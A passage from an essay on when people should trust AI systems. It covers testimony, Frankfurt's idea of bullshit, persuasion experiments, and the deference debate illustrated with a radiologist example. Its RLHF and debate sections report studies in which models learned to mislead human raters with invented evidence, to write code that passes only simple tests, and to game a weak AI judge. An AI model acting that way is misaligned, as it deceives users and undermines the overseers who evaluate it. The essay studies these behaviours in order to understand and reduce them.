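But most adults have heard that chatbots make confident mistakes, which is a reason for doubt on either view. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, also argues that the ways people judge more familiar sources don't carry over easily. Hesitation or vague detail from a stranger can be a warning, for instance, but a chatbot can be fluent and specific about something it has made up. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but that nobody should believe it merely on its say-so, the way one might believe the neighbor. That fits the limits of a track record, since a good record in medicine gives a user grounds to believe a model's medical answers but very little reason to believe it about whether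 the road is closed.

The other difference is in what may have gone wrong when an answer is false. DuVall describes Elizabeth Fricker's example of a friend who says she has seen flying saucers. The friend may be joking or mistaken, or there may really have been flying saucers. Fricker thinks a listener should believe her only if the best explanation of why she said it is that she is sincere and competent. A system with no beliefs can't be sincere or insincere, so only its competence is in question. A system with something like beliefs could also say what it "believes" to be false, perhaps because training rewarded answers that people liked.

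Developers would have to fix these two faults differently. Better data might help a system that is mistaken, but it would do little for one that already represents the truth internally and says something else. Researchers may be able to tell which fault a system has by using methods like Marks and Tegmark's. A user who sees only the answer can't, and she has to check it against another source either way.

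## How persuasion differs from showing that something is true

A user who can't check an answer against another source may judge it by how convincing it is. Plato thought that people who do this can be right without having knowledge. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias agrees with Socrates that there are two kinds of persuasion. One gives people knowledge, and the other, which orators use in the law courts, gives them conviction without knowledge. Gorgias is proud of the second kind and says he has often used it to talk patients into treatment when his brother, a doctor, couldn't. Socrates replies that an orator can be more persuasive than a doctor only in front of people who know no medicine.

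The treatment may have been what the patients needed, so an orator can persuade people this way without saying anything false. The jurors in the *Theaetetus* likewise reach a true verdict without knowing that it is true. Socrates says that the water clock in Athenian courts left too little time to teach jurors the truth about a robbery they hadn't seen, but that a skilled speaker could still persuade them. Presumably the speaker could have persuaded them of the opposite just as easily.

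### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the bullshitter as a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. He says whatever makes the impression he wants, and some of it may be true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he wants his listener to believe something else. Frankfurt considered the bullshitter a greater enemy of the truth than the liar.

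In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to ChatGPT. They objected to the common practice of saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes something up, because the word implies that it normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They argued that ChatGPT produces text that resembles human writing, and that it does so in the same way whether the text is true or false. They called its output "soft" bullshit, meaning that it comes from something with no concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and they were more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces it.

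One objection to calling a language model's output bullshit is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats language models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, but this assumes what the objection denies. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, so it avoids the problem, but it is broad enough to include the readings of a fuel gauge, which nobody calls bullshit.

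The comparison with the gauge also suggests a more serious objection, which is that a system with no concern for truth can still produce outputs that depend on what is true. The gauge reads half full because the tank is half full. A language model names Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia largely because people who wrote about Mongolia mostly got it right. Marks and Tegmark's experiment suggests that some models respond to an internal signal of whether a statement is true. So it is more useful to ask how much the truth affects a model's outputs on a given subject, and whether training has strengthened or weakened that effect.

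*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training has made the problem worse, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". This is overstated, since raters notice some errors and mark them down. But a model gains nothing from being accurate where raters can't tell the difference. *Machine Bullshit* introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and reports that training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference. It also found that such training made paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, more frequent and more harmful.

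*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* introduces the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people get "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A search engine returns a list of documents, and the user has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot returns one finished answer, so the user can easily skip that work.

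The paper bases this partly on the bleak view that language models only follow statistical patterns in text, and that more data makes them more convincing but no more knowledgeable. That view is hard to reconcile with AI systems that forecast events about as well as professionals do. But the paper's description of the reader doesn't depend on that view. Someone who believes an answer because it reads well has a poor reason for believing it, however good the system is. Gorgias's patients believed him for the same kind of reason.

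### When being convinced is evidence

The difference between persuading someone and showing her that something is true can be made exact with a little probability theory. Suppose Nadia hears an argument for a claim that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. Let t be the chance that the arguer convinces her if the claim is true, and f the chance that he convinces her if it is false. If she ends up convinced, the probability that the claim is true is

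0.5t / (0.5t + 0.5f) = t / (t + f)

| Convinces her if the claim is true | Convinces her if it is false | Probability that a claim that convinced her is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |

Given 200 such claims, 100 true and 100 false, an arguer with the rates in the first row convinces her of 80 true claims and 80 false ones, so being convinced gives her no evidence that a claim is true. With the rates in the second row, he convinces her of 80 true claims and 40 false ones, so two thirds of the claims she accepts are true. Being convinced is therefore evidence for a claim only if true claims convince her more often than false ones do.

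The arguer in the third row rarely convinces her of anything, but when he does, it is as good a sign that the claim is true as when the arguer in the second row convinces her. His truth advantage is only 5 percentage points, compared with 40 for the other arguer. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, so knowing the difference between them isn't enough.

An arguer's past record can give good grounds for believing a claim even when its argument adds none. Suppose an assistant argues for true claims nine times out of ten, but convinces Nadia equally often whether it is right or wrong. Any claim it argues for has a 90 percent chance of being true before she hears the argument, and the same chance after the argument has convinced her. She has good grounds for believing the claim, but she would have had the same grounds if the assistant had only told her which side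 it was on.

Nadia has more to go on than the fact that she is convinced, because she can also examine the argument. If she is good at that, bad arguments will convince her less often, which makes f smaller. So we could say that an arguer shows her that a claim is true if he convinces her in a way that probably wouldn't have worked had it been false. Lean comes close to the ideal, since it accepts correct formal proofs and rejects incorrect ones. Nadia's own rates will vary with the subject and how much time she has, and she usually doesn't know what they are, though experiments can give some idea.

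### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

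They also gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved them by 8.3 points, and one that appealed to their moral values did worse. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

The researchers then used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, there were 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

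The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of whatever makes a model produce so many claims. The experiments can't directly measure whether truth has an advantage in persuasion, because most political positions aren't simply true or false. But they show that a model can become more persuasive while its claims become less accurate.

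*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap slightly, to 4.1 points.

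The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

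Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of what they heard that was inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

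Thirteen averages aren't many, and slowing the AI down changed several things at once, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

### Whether people are easier to convince of the truth

To measure a truth advantage, researchers need questions with right answers. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was about which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size. Participants chose one of two answers to each question and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the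 researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

In the first four conversations, the assistant built a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The participants in the first two experiments were psychology students. Their fifth question was one they were unsure about, and the assistant's answer to it was correct about half the time. The table gives the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer.

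| | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, students were as likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, 61 percent followed the one that had always been wrong.

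In the third experiment, the assistant had the harder task of talking students out of a correct answer they felt sure of. With feedback, it succeeded 67 percent of the time if it had always been right before and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

None of this shows whether true claims are easier to argue for. An assistant that has always been right may persuade more people just because of its record. So Jones and colleagues also looked at first conversations, when the assistant had no record yet, and at last conversations in which its record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. In 677 such conversations, AI assistants persuaded people 81 percent of the time when the assistants were right and 71 percent when they were wrong. By Nadia's formula, if a claim had a 50 percent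 chance of being true, learning that such an assistant had convinced someone of it would raise that chance only to 53 percent.

The fourth experiment included human persuaders, whom the researchers likewise told which answer to defend. In the last conversation they succeeded 65 percent of the time when they were right and 33 percent when they were wrong, which would raise a claim from 50 percent to 66. The corresponding rates for the AI were 78 and 63 percent, which would raise it to 55. The AI was the better persuader, but people learned less from being persuaded by it. (The AI's truth advantage wasn't reliably smaller than the humans', so this comparison could be partly luck.)

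The truth advantage was also larger for people who were more confident in their first answer. The researchers estimate that it was about one percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident and about 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. Most of it came from people who were confident and right, and therefore hard to mislead. This fits what Socrates told Gorgias about audiences that know no medicine. But people mostly consult an AI system about things they don't already know. Confidence isn't a reliable safeguard either, since 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

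Conversation seems to matter too. In the third experiment, some students saw only a message that named an answer, with no argument, and these messages were no more persuasive when the answer was true. Some false answers are hard to defend once the other person can ask questions. For example, a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size on day nine. When the assistant had to argue for day five, it conceded 54 percent of the time.

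Concessions like this explain part of the overall advantage, which falls just short of statistical significance without them. Another possible explanation is that a model argues better for the answer it would have given anyway, which was usually the right one on these questions. If so, the advantage would disappear on questions where the model is mistaken, which is where people would need it most.

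Experiments on conspiracy theories have also found that the truth has little natural advantage in persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of these theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People rated the model's arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than its arguments against them.

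The standard version of GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. It raised one participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior from 49 to 99 percent. In a second conversation, the AI corrected its false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10 percent. After the corrections, participants on average believed the theory less than they had at the start.

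When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became better at arguing against conspiracy theories than for them. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did try, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so a fact-checker who checked each sentence might find no errors.

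Newer models behaved very differently from one another, even when they were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly argued for the conspiracy theory as instructed, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. So the way a developer builds a system may give truth an advantage, even if users are no better at spotting falsehoods.

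### Whether facts do the persuading

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides good evidence that people don't believe everything they are told fluently, though these results can make it seem that they do. The researchers recruited people who believed in a conspiracy theory, most of them strongly, and had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on average. They then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones mattered.

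In one version, the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or reasoned counterarguments, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other change detectably weakened the effect. It made no clear difference whether people knew the AI wanted to change their minds, or whether the researchers presented the conversation as a debate or told the AI only to inform people. Shorter replies didn't detectably weaken the effect either, although they roughly halved how much the AI wrote and cut the number of claims by about a third. This is some evidence that relevance matters as well as quantity, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

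People apparently respond to evidence and not just to charm, but they can do so without being able to tell whether the evidence is genuine. In *Just the Facts*, the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so the study couldn't show whether invented facts would have worked as well in support of them. In the experiments with GPT-4o they did, at least on average. Both sets of results make sense if people are persuaded by what looks like relevant evidence and usually can't check it during a conversation. Whether they end up believing something true then depends mostly on where the claimed facts come from.

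More encouragingly, in the experiments with GPT-4o, very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Without its safeguards, it moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points when arguing against the theory, but only 7 percent when arguing for it. So good evidence may have an advantage in changing someone's mind completely, even though the averages are the same.

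### Training on human approval

A developer can make a model's errors more convincing without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The developer wants correct answers, but the method rewards answers that people approve of. If people can't see what is wrong with a convincing answer, it scores as high as a correct one.

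In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. Like the jurors with their water clock, they had little time, but they could consult the passage and run the programs.

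Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. In one setup with the passages, people accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards. Wen and colleagues don't use Nadia's formula, but we can use it to illustrate how much less reliable people's approval became. If people accepted 80 percent of correct answers throughout, and half of all answers were correct, an accepted answer would have had a 66 percent chance of being right before training and a 55 percent chance afterwards.

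The models had learned to defend wrong answers by selecting or inventing favorable evidence, and by making consistent arguments with subtle gaps. Their programs became harder to read, and more often passed simple tests while failing difficult ones. The test results are not surprising, since the programming task rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose that reward because human evaluators had mostly written simple tests themselves.

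The models had about seven billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current systems. Later researchers have looked for the effect in other settings. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer can look well sourced when it isn't, and that people can tell the difference only by checking the sources. Checking takes a lot of work, so the collection of people's preferences usually leaves it out.

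When a program can check the final answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. For other tasks, they increasingly use an AI model as the judge. This saves human labor, but an AI judge can be fooled too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. After a while, the judge's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

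### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed helping a weak judge by having two AI systems, each more knowledgeable than the judge, argue for opposing answers. The hope is that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Most experiments compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and researchers make it the wrong one half the time.

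The judge is correct when she accepts a true claim or rejects a false one. If the adviser is right half the time, her accuracy is therefore (t + 1 − f) / 2, or 50 percent plus half the truth advantage. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result. So a single adviser's truth advantage shrank as the adviser became more capable.

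Judges tend to do better when they hear both sides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were more accurate with debates than with a single adviser. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Debate between two AI systems improved their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3 percent.

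*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain. Human judges went from 41 percent correct before a debate to 58 percent after it, while weaker AI models in the same role did not improve. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from about 51 to 58 percent, but the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so the rise gives no real support to the claim.

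Kenton and colleagues note that debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first experiments, which used human debaters and only one or two rounds, and that later results were mixed when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. They think the main benefit may appear only when developers use debate to train a model, and they designed their own experiment to test this.

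In their version, one copy of the model solved a mathematics problem and another copy criticized the solution. The weaker judge read both and decided whether the answer was right. Training rewarded the solver more when the judge accepted the solution and the critic more when the judge rejected it. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at recognizing correct answers throughout training, and the solver's accuracy held up, whereas it had declined without one. At its best, the solver got 74.7 percent of new problems right, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when a program checked the answers directly. The gain at the peak is modest, but it may matter more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

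But the critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time because the AI judge favored length. The judge apparently had a weakness much like that of the people who talked with Hackenburg's fast-writing models. With a limit of 150 words or less, the training worked, though the researchers say the limit also stops the critic from explaining some points as clearly as it should.

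### Answers that are easier to check

Another approach is to train a model to write answers whose errors are easy to find. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school math problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to write solutions in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" solver for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and the "sneaky" solver for incorrect solutions that the verifier judged correct.

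Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solver learned to write solutions that the verifier could follow. As training went on, people who had taken no part in it also judged the helpful solver's work more accurately when they had limited time. By comparison, training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder for people to check.

The method seems promising because it directly targets the two rates in Nadia's formula, rewarding a model for being convincing only when it is right. But as training went on, it made correct solutions clearer and also made the sneaky solver's mistakes harder for people to catch. Developers can release the helpful solver and withhold the sneaky one, but a reader who has only a clear and convincing solution still has to find out which kind of model wrote it or work through the steps herself.

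## When to defer to a system that is right more often than you

Someone who can't judge an argument may still know how often its source has been right. Ruth, a radiologist, thinks a shadow on a patient's scan is harmless. A program classifies the shadow as a tumor, and it has been right about such scans more often than she has. She can set her own reasons aside and accept the program's verdict, or weigh the verdict together with her reasons. Philosophers already disagreed about this choice when the better judge was another person.

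### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces her other reasons instead of adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. It applies only if the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski wrote mainly about people and communities, including the Catholic Church, but she allows that a GPS system can be authoritative too.

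She modelled the view on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority and also uses his argument from track records. Suppose an investor's adviser knows better than she does when to sell shares. If the investor follows the advice except when she strongly disagrees, she will mostly be wrong when she overrules it, unless her strong feelings are unusually accurate. Raz concluded that she can make as few mistakes as the adviser only if she lets the adviser's judgement replace hers completely.

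The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts preemption but not this argument for it. An investor must either sell or hold, but a believer can also suspend judgement, which may be safer when she and an authority disagree. Zagzebski replies that the authority can recommend suspending judgement too, so a person still does best by following the authority. She grants that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

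The rival "total evidence" view is that a person should give an authority's opinion a lot of weight but consider it along with their other reasons. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives several arguments for this view, including that authorities don't know everything. As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Bocheński carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed, but the instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons.

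Another argument, from Katherine Dormandy, is that if someone has an independent reason for what an authority believes, that reason and the authority's word together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. Defenders of preemption worry that this counts some reasons twice, since the authority may already have used them. That is a good argument for giving little extra weight to reasons the authority has already used, but it doesn't apply to reasons the authority never had.

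Jäger also mentions a doctor from Zagzebski's book who has always given sane advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority, but he can notice that something is wrong only if he has kept some of his own beliefs about pills. So even a defender of preemption needs people to keep some of what they know. Jennifer Lackey, in *To preempt or not to preempt*, rejects any general policy and argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

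### Lange on artificial authorities

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this dispute to machines. Lange thinks some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are reliably better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. He doesn't require them to have beliefs. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) likewise argues that AI can be a source of authority whether or not it is an expert.

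Raz's argument seems especially strong for such systems, because the gap between the system and its user can be so large. Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI, on the basis of three objections that he thinks are worse for machines than for people:

1. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows. When a system is opaque and has an excellent record, users may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
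2. People in an irrational community will pick irrational authorities, and preemption then gives them no way to correct their beliefs. AI systems can also shape what their users see, and they don't hesitate or show other familiar signs of failure.
3. Preemption makes people stop relying on good reasons of their own. If a system returns only a verdict, a doctor who defers to it gives up her medical reasons and gets none in exchange.

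The first objection seems the most important, because nobody can look inside most systems to see what information they used. The second is too sweeping, since AlphaFold's confidence scores, for instance, are a fairly good sign of where it fails.

Lange instead proposes treating a system's output as a "contributory" reason. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if the question lies outside the system's validated field, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system's output plausibly doesn't reflect. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for an authority, although some narrow medical imaging programs come close.

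This rule is closer to preemption than it sounds, because the user does what Zagzebski would advise whenever none of the four exceptions applies. The rule also doesn't specify how good the user's reasons must be before she should overrule the system under the last exception. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange adds that an output's weight should be proportional to the system's demonstrated reliability. We can calculate that weight in a simple case.

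### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose that Ruth is right about 80 percent of scans and the program about 95 percent. Half of the scans show tumors, and each of them is as accurate on tumors as on harmless shadows. Their errors are also independent, so the program does no worse on the scans that fool Ruth. Out of 1,000 scans, the results would on average be:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
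|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 760 | 40 |
| Ruth wrong | 190 | 10 |

They disagree about 230 scans, and the program is right about 190 of those (83 percent). They agree about the other 770 and are right about 760 (99 percent).

These figures support Raz's argument. Ruth will be correct on 950 scans if she always accepts the program's verdict, but on only 875 if she sticks to her own opinion in a random half of the disagreements.

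But she may know something that neither her record nor the program's verdict reflects. Perhaps she has found a scan from ten years ago with the same shadow on it. Let L be the probability of finding such evidence if her answer is right, divided by the probability of finding it if the program's answer is right. Before she found it, the odds in favor of the program were 190 to 40, or 4.75 to 1. The odds in favor of her answer are now

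(40 / 190) × L = L / 4.75

So her answer is more likely to be right than the program's only if L is greater than 4.75. If old scans like this turn up for 60 percent of harmless shadows and 5 percent of tumors, L is 12 and she has a 72 percent chance of being right. If the figure for tumors is 20 percent instead, L is 3 and her chance is 39 percent.

The threshold of 4.75 also follows from the two records. Ruth is right four times for every time she is wrong, the program is right 19 times for every error, and 19 divided by 4 is 4.75. She should trust herself on any recognizable kind of scan where she is right more than 95 percent of the time and the program does no better than usual. But feeling sure isn't enough, because people in experiments on AI advice were often wrong when they felt very confident.

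Ruth can use the threshold to decide what to believe, but what she should do also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If the program calls a shadow harmless and she thinks it is a tumor, there is still a 17 percent chance that she is right, which may be enough to justify a biopsy.

In this example, preemption and weighing nearly always lead to the same verdict, because Ruth will rarely have evidence strong enough to overrule the program. The two approaches differ in how confident she should be. If she discards her own opinion, she should be 95 percent confident in every verdict, whereas if she keeps it, she can be 99 percent confident when she and the program agree and 83 percent when they don't. This also supports Keren's point about suspending judgement. Someone who wants to be 90 percent sure before she believes anything should suspend judgement on the disputed scans, and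 the program can't identify those scans for her, because her opinion isn't one of its inputs.

### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because the program may have learned radiologists' mistakes from the scans they labelled, and a blurred image may mislead both Ruth and the program. Let c be the percentage of scans that both get wrong. Then the program is right and Ruth is wrong on about 20 − c percent of scans, and Ruth is right and the program is wrong on about 5 − c percent.

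| Both wrong | Program right when they disagree | Odds Ruth's evidence must beat | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 4 to 1 | 100% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 83% | 4.75 to 1 | 99% |
| 3% | 89% | 8.5 to 1 | 96% |
| 4% | 94% | 16 to 1 | 95% |
| 5% | 100% | no evidence is enough | 94% |

The more errors they share, the stronger Ruth's evidence has to be and the less their agreement supports their answer. In the last row, Ruth makes every mistake the program makes, so the program is right whenever they disagree. When they agree, they are slightly less likely to be right than the program is on an average scan, because all the program's errors are on scans where they agree.

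A hospital that asks a radiologist to confirm each of a program's verdicts may get much less protection than it expects, because the two may make the same errors. Their individual accuracy rates aren't enough to determine how many errors they share, so someone would have to compare both sets of verdicts with the correct answers.

### Whether people and systems do better together

In principle, Ruth and the program could do better together than either does alone. Suppose the hospital orders a decisive test whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, it will get 990 of the 1,000 scans right and need 230 tests. If they are both wrong on the same 40 scans, it will need 170 tests and get 960 scans right, only ten more than the program alone.

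Most experiments have found that a person working with an AI does no better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70 percent of unassisted people. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone.

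Their earlier review, from 2024, covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies, but found much the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 compared with the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) splits the second comparison by whether the person or the AI was better. The combination gained 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. We would expect this if people often overrule a better system without good enough evidence.

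The new review also found that combinations of a person and an AI did relatively better when each handled different parts of a task. This may be a useful lead, but Vaccaro and colleagues call such comparisons exploratory. The experiments vary enormously, and because the review includes only published, peer-reviewed work, its findings probably apply more to older models than to current ones. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the review. A model from another company checked samples of their work, but the researchers point out that different models may make similar errors.

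How doctors use an AI system seems to matter. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

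Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to do better with a customized version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both. Of the 70 clinicians in the trial, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82, up from 75 before they saw the AI's. The AI alone scored 87 percent according to the results section and 90 according to the abstract. The differences between the AI and the assisted clinicians were not statistically significant, so the clinicians had roughly caught up with the AI but not surpassed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone.

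Everett and colleagues also noticed signs of shared error. They had told the AI to analyze each case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers sometimes influenced its analysis. If so, the AI's agreement with a clinician was not a fully independent second opinion.

A person and an AI working together sometimes do better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. About 85 percent of the AI drafts that physicians had revised received a high rating, compared with 65 percent of texts by physicians alone and 53 percent by AI alone. However, these ratings reflect how good the texts seemed to readers, and it is easier for two contributors to each add something to an explanation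 than to a yes-or-no answer.

### Complementarity as evidence

A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than the better of the two makes alone. Many researchers treat this as the goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think it should be one kind of evidence that the person and the system form a reliable process. They extend computational reliabilism, which bases justification on outside evidence of reliability, to a person and a system working together. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis that a doctor and a system make together if their way of working together is reliable. A history of complementarity is one sign that it is. Other signs include good training for the people involved and continued monitoring after the software changes.

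They give good reasons not to require complementarity. Nobody can improve on a program that is always right, but someone who always defers to it will be reliable. Complementarity isn't enough either, since a poor doctor and a poor program may make slightly fewer errors together than either does alone and still be bad. Measuring it also requires knowing the correct answers, so Ruth can't use it to decide whom to believe about today's scan. And a small gain may not be worth the time and effort, as in the example with 170 tests for ten scans.

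All of this supports using complementarity as evidence. It still matters when a hospital is deciding whether a person should have the last word. A patient may feel reassured that a doctor can overrule the program, but if the doctor does so badly, the patient would be safer without the review.

### When the system is better than its graders

All these comparisons depend on someone knowing the right answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. Only the final diagnosis had a fixed correct answer, so they graded everything else using their own expert opinion. If an AI had a better idea than the graders about what to do next, they might well have marked it down.

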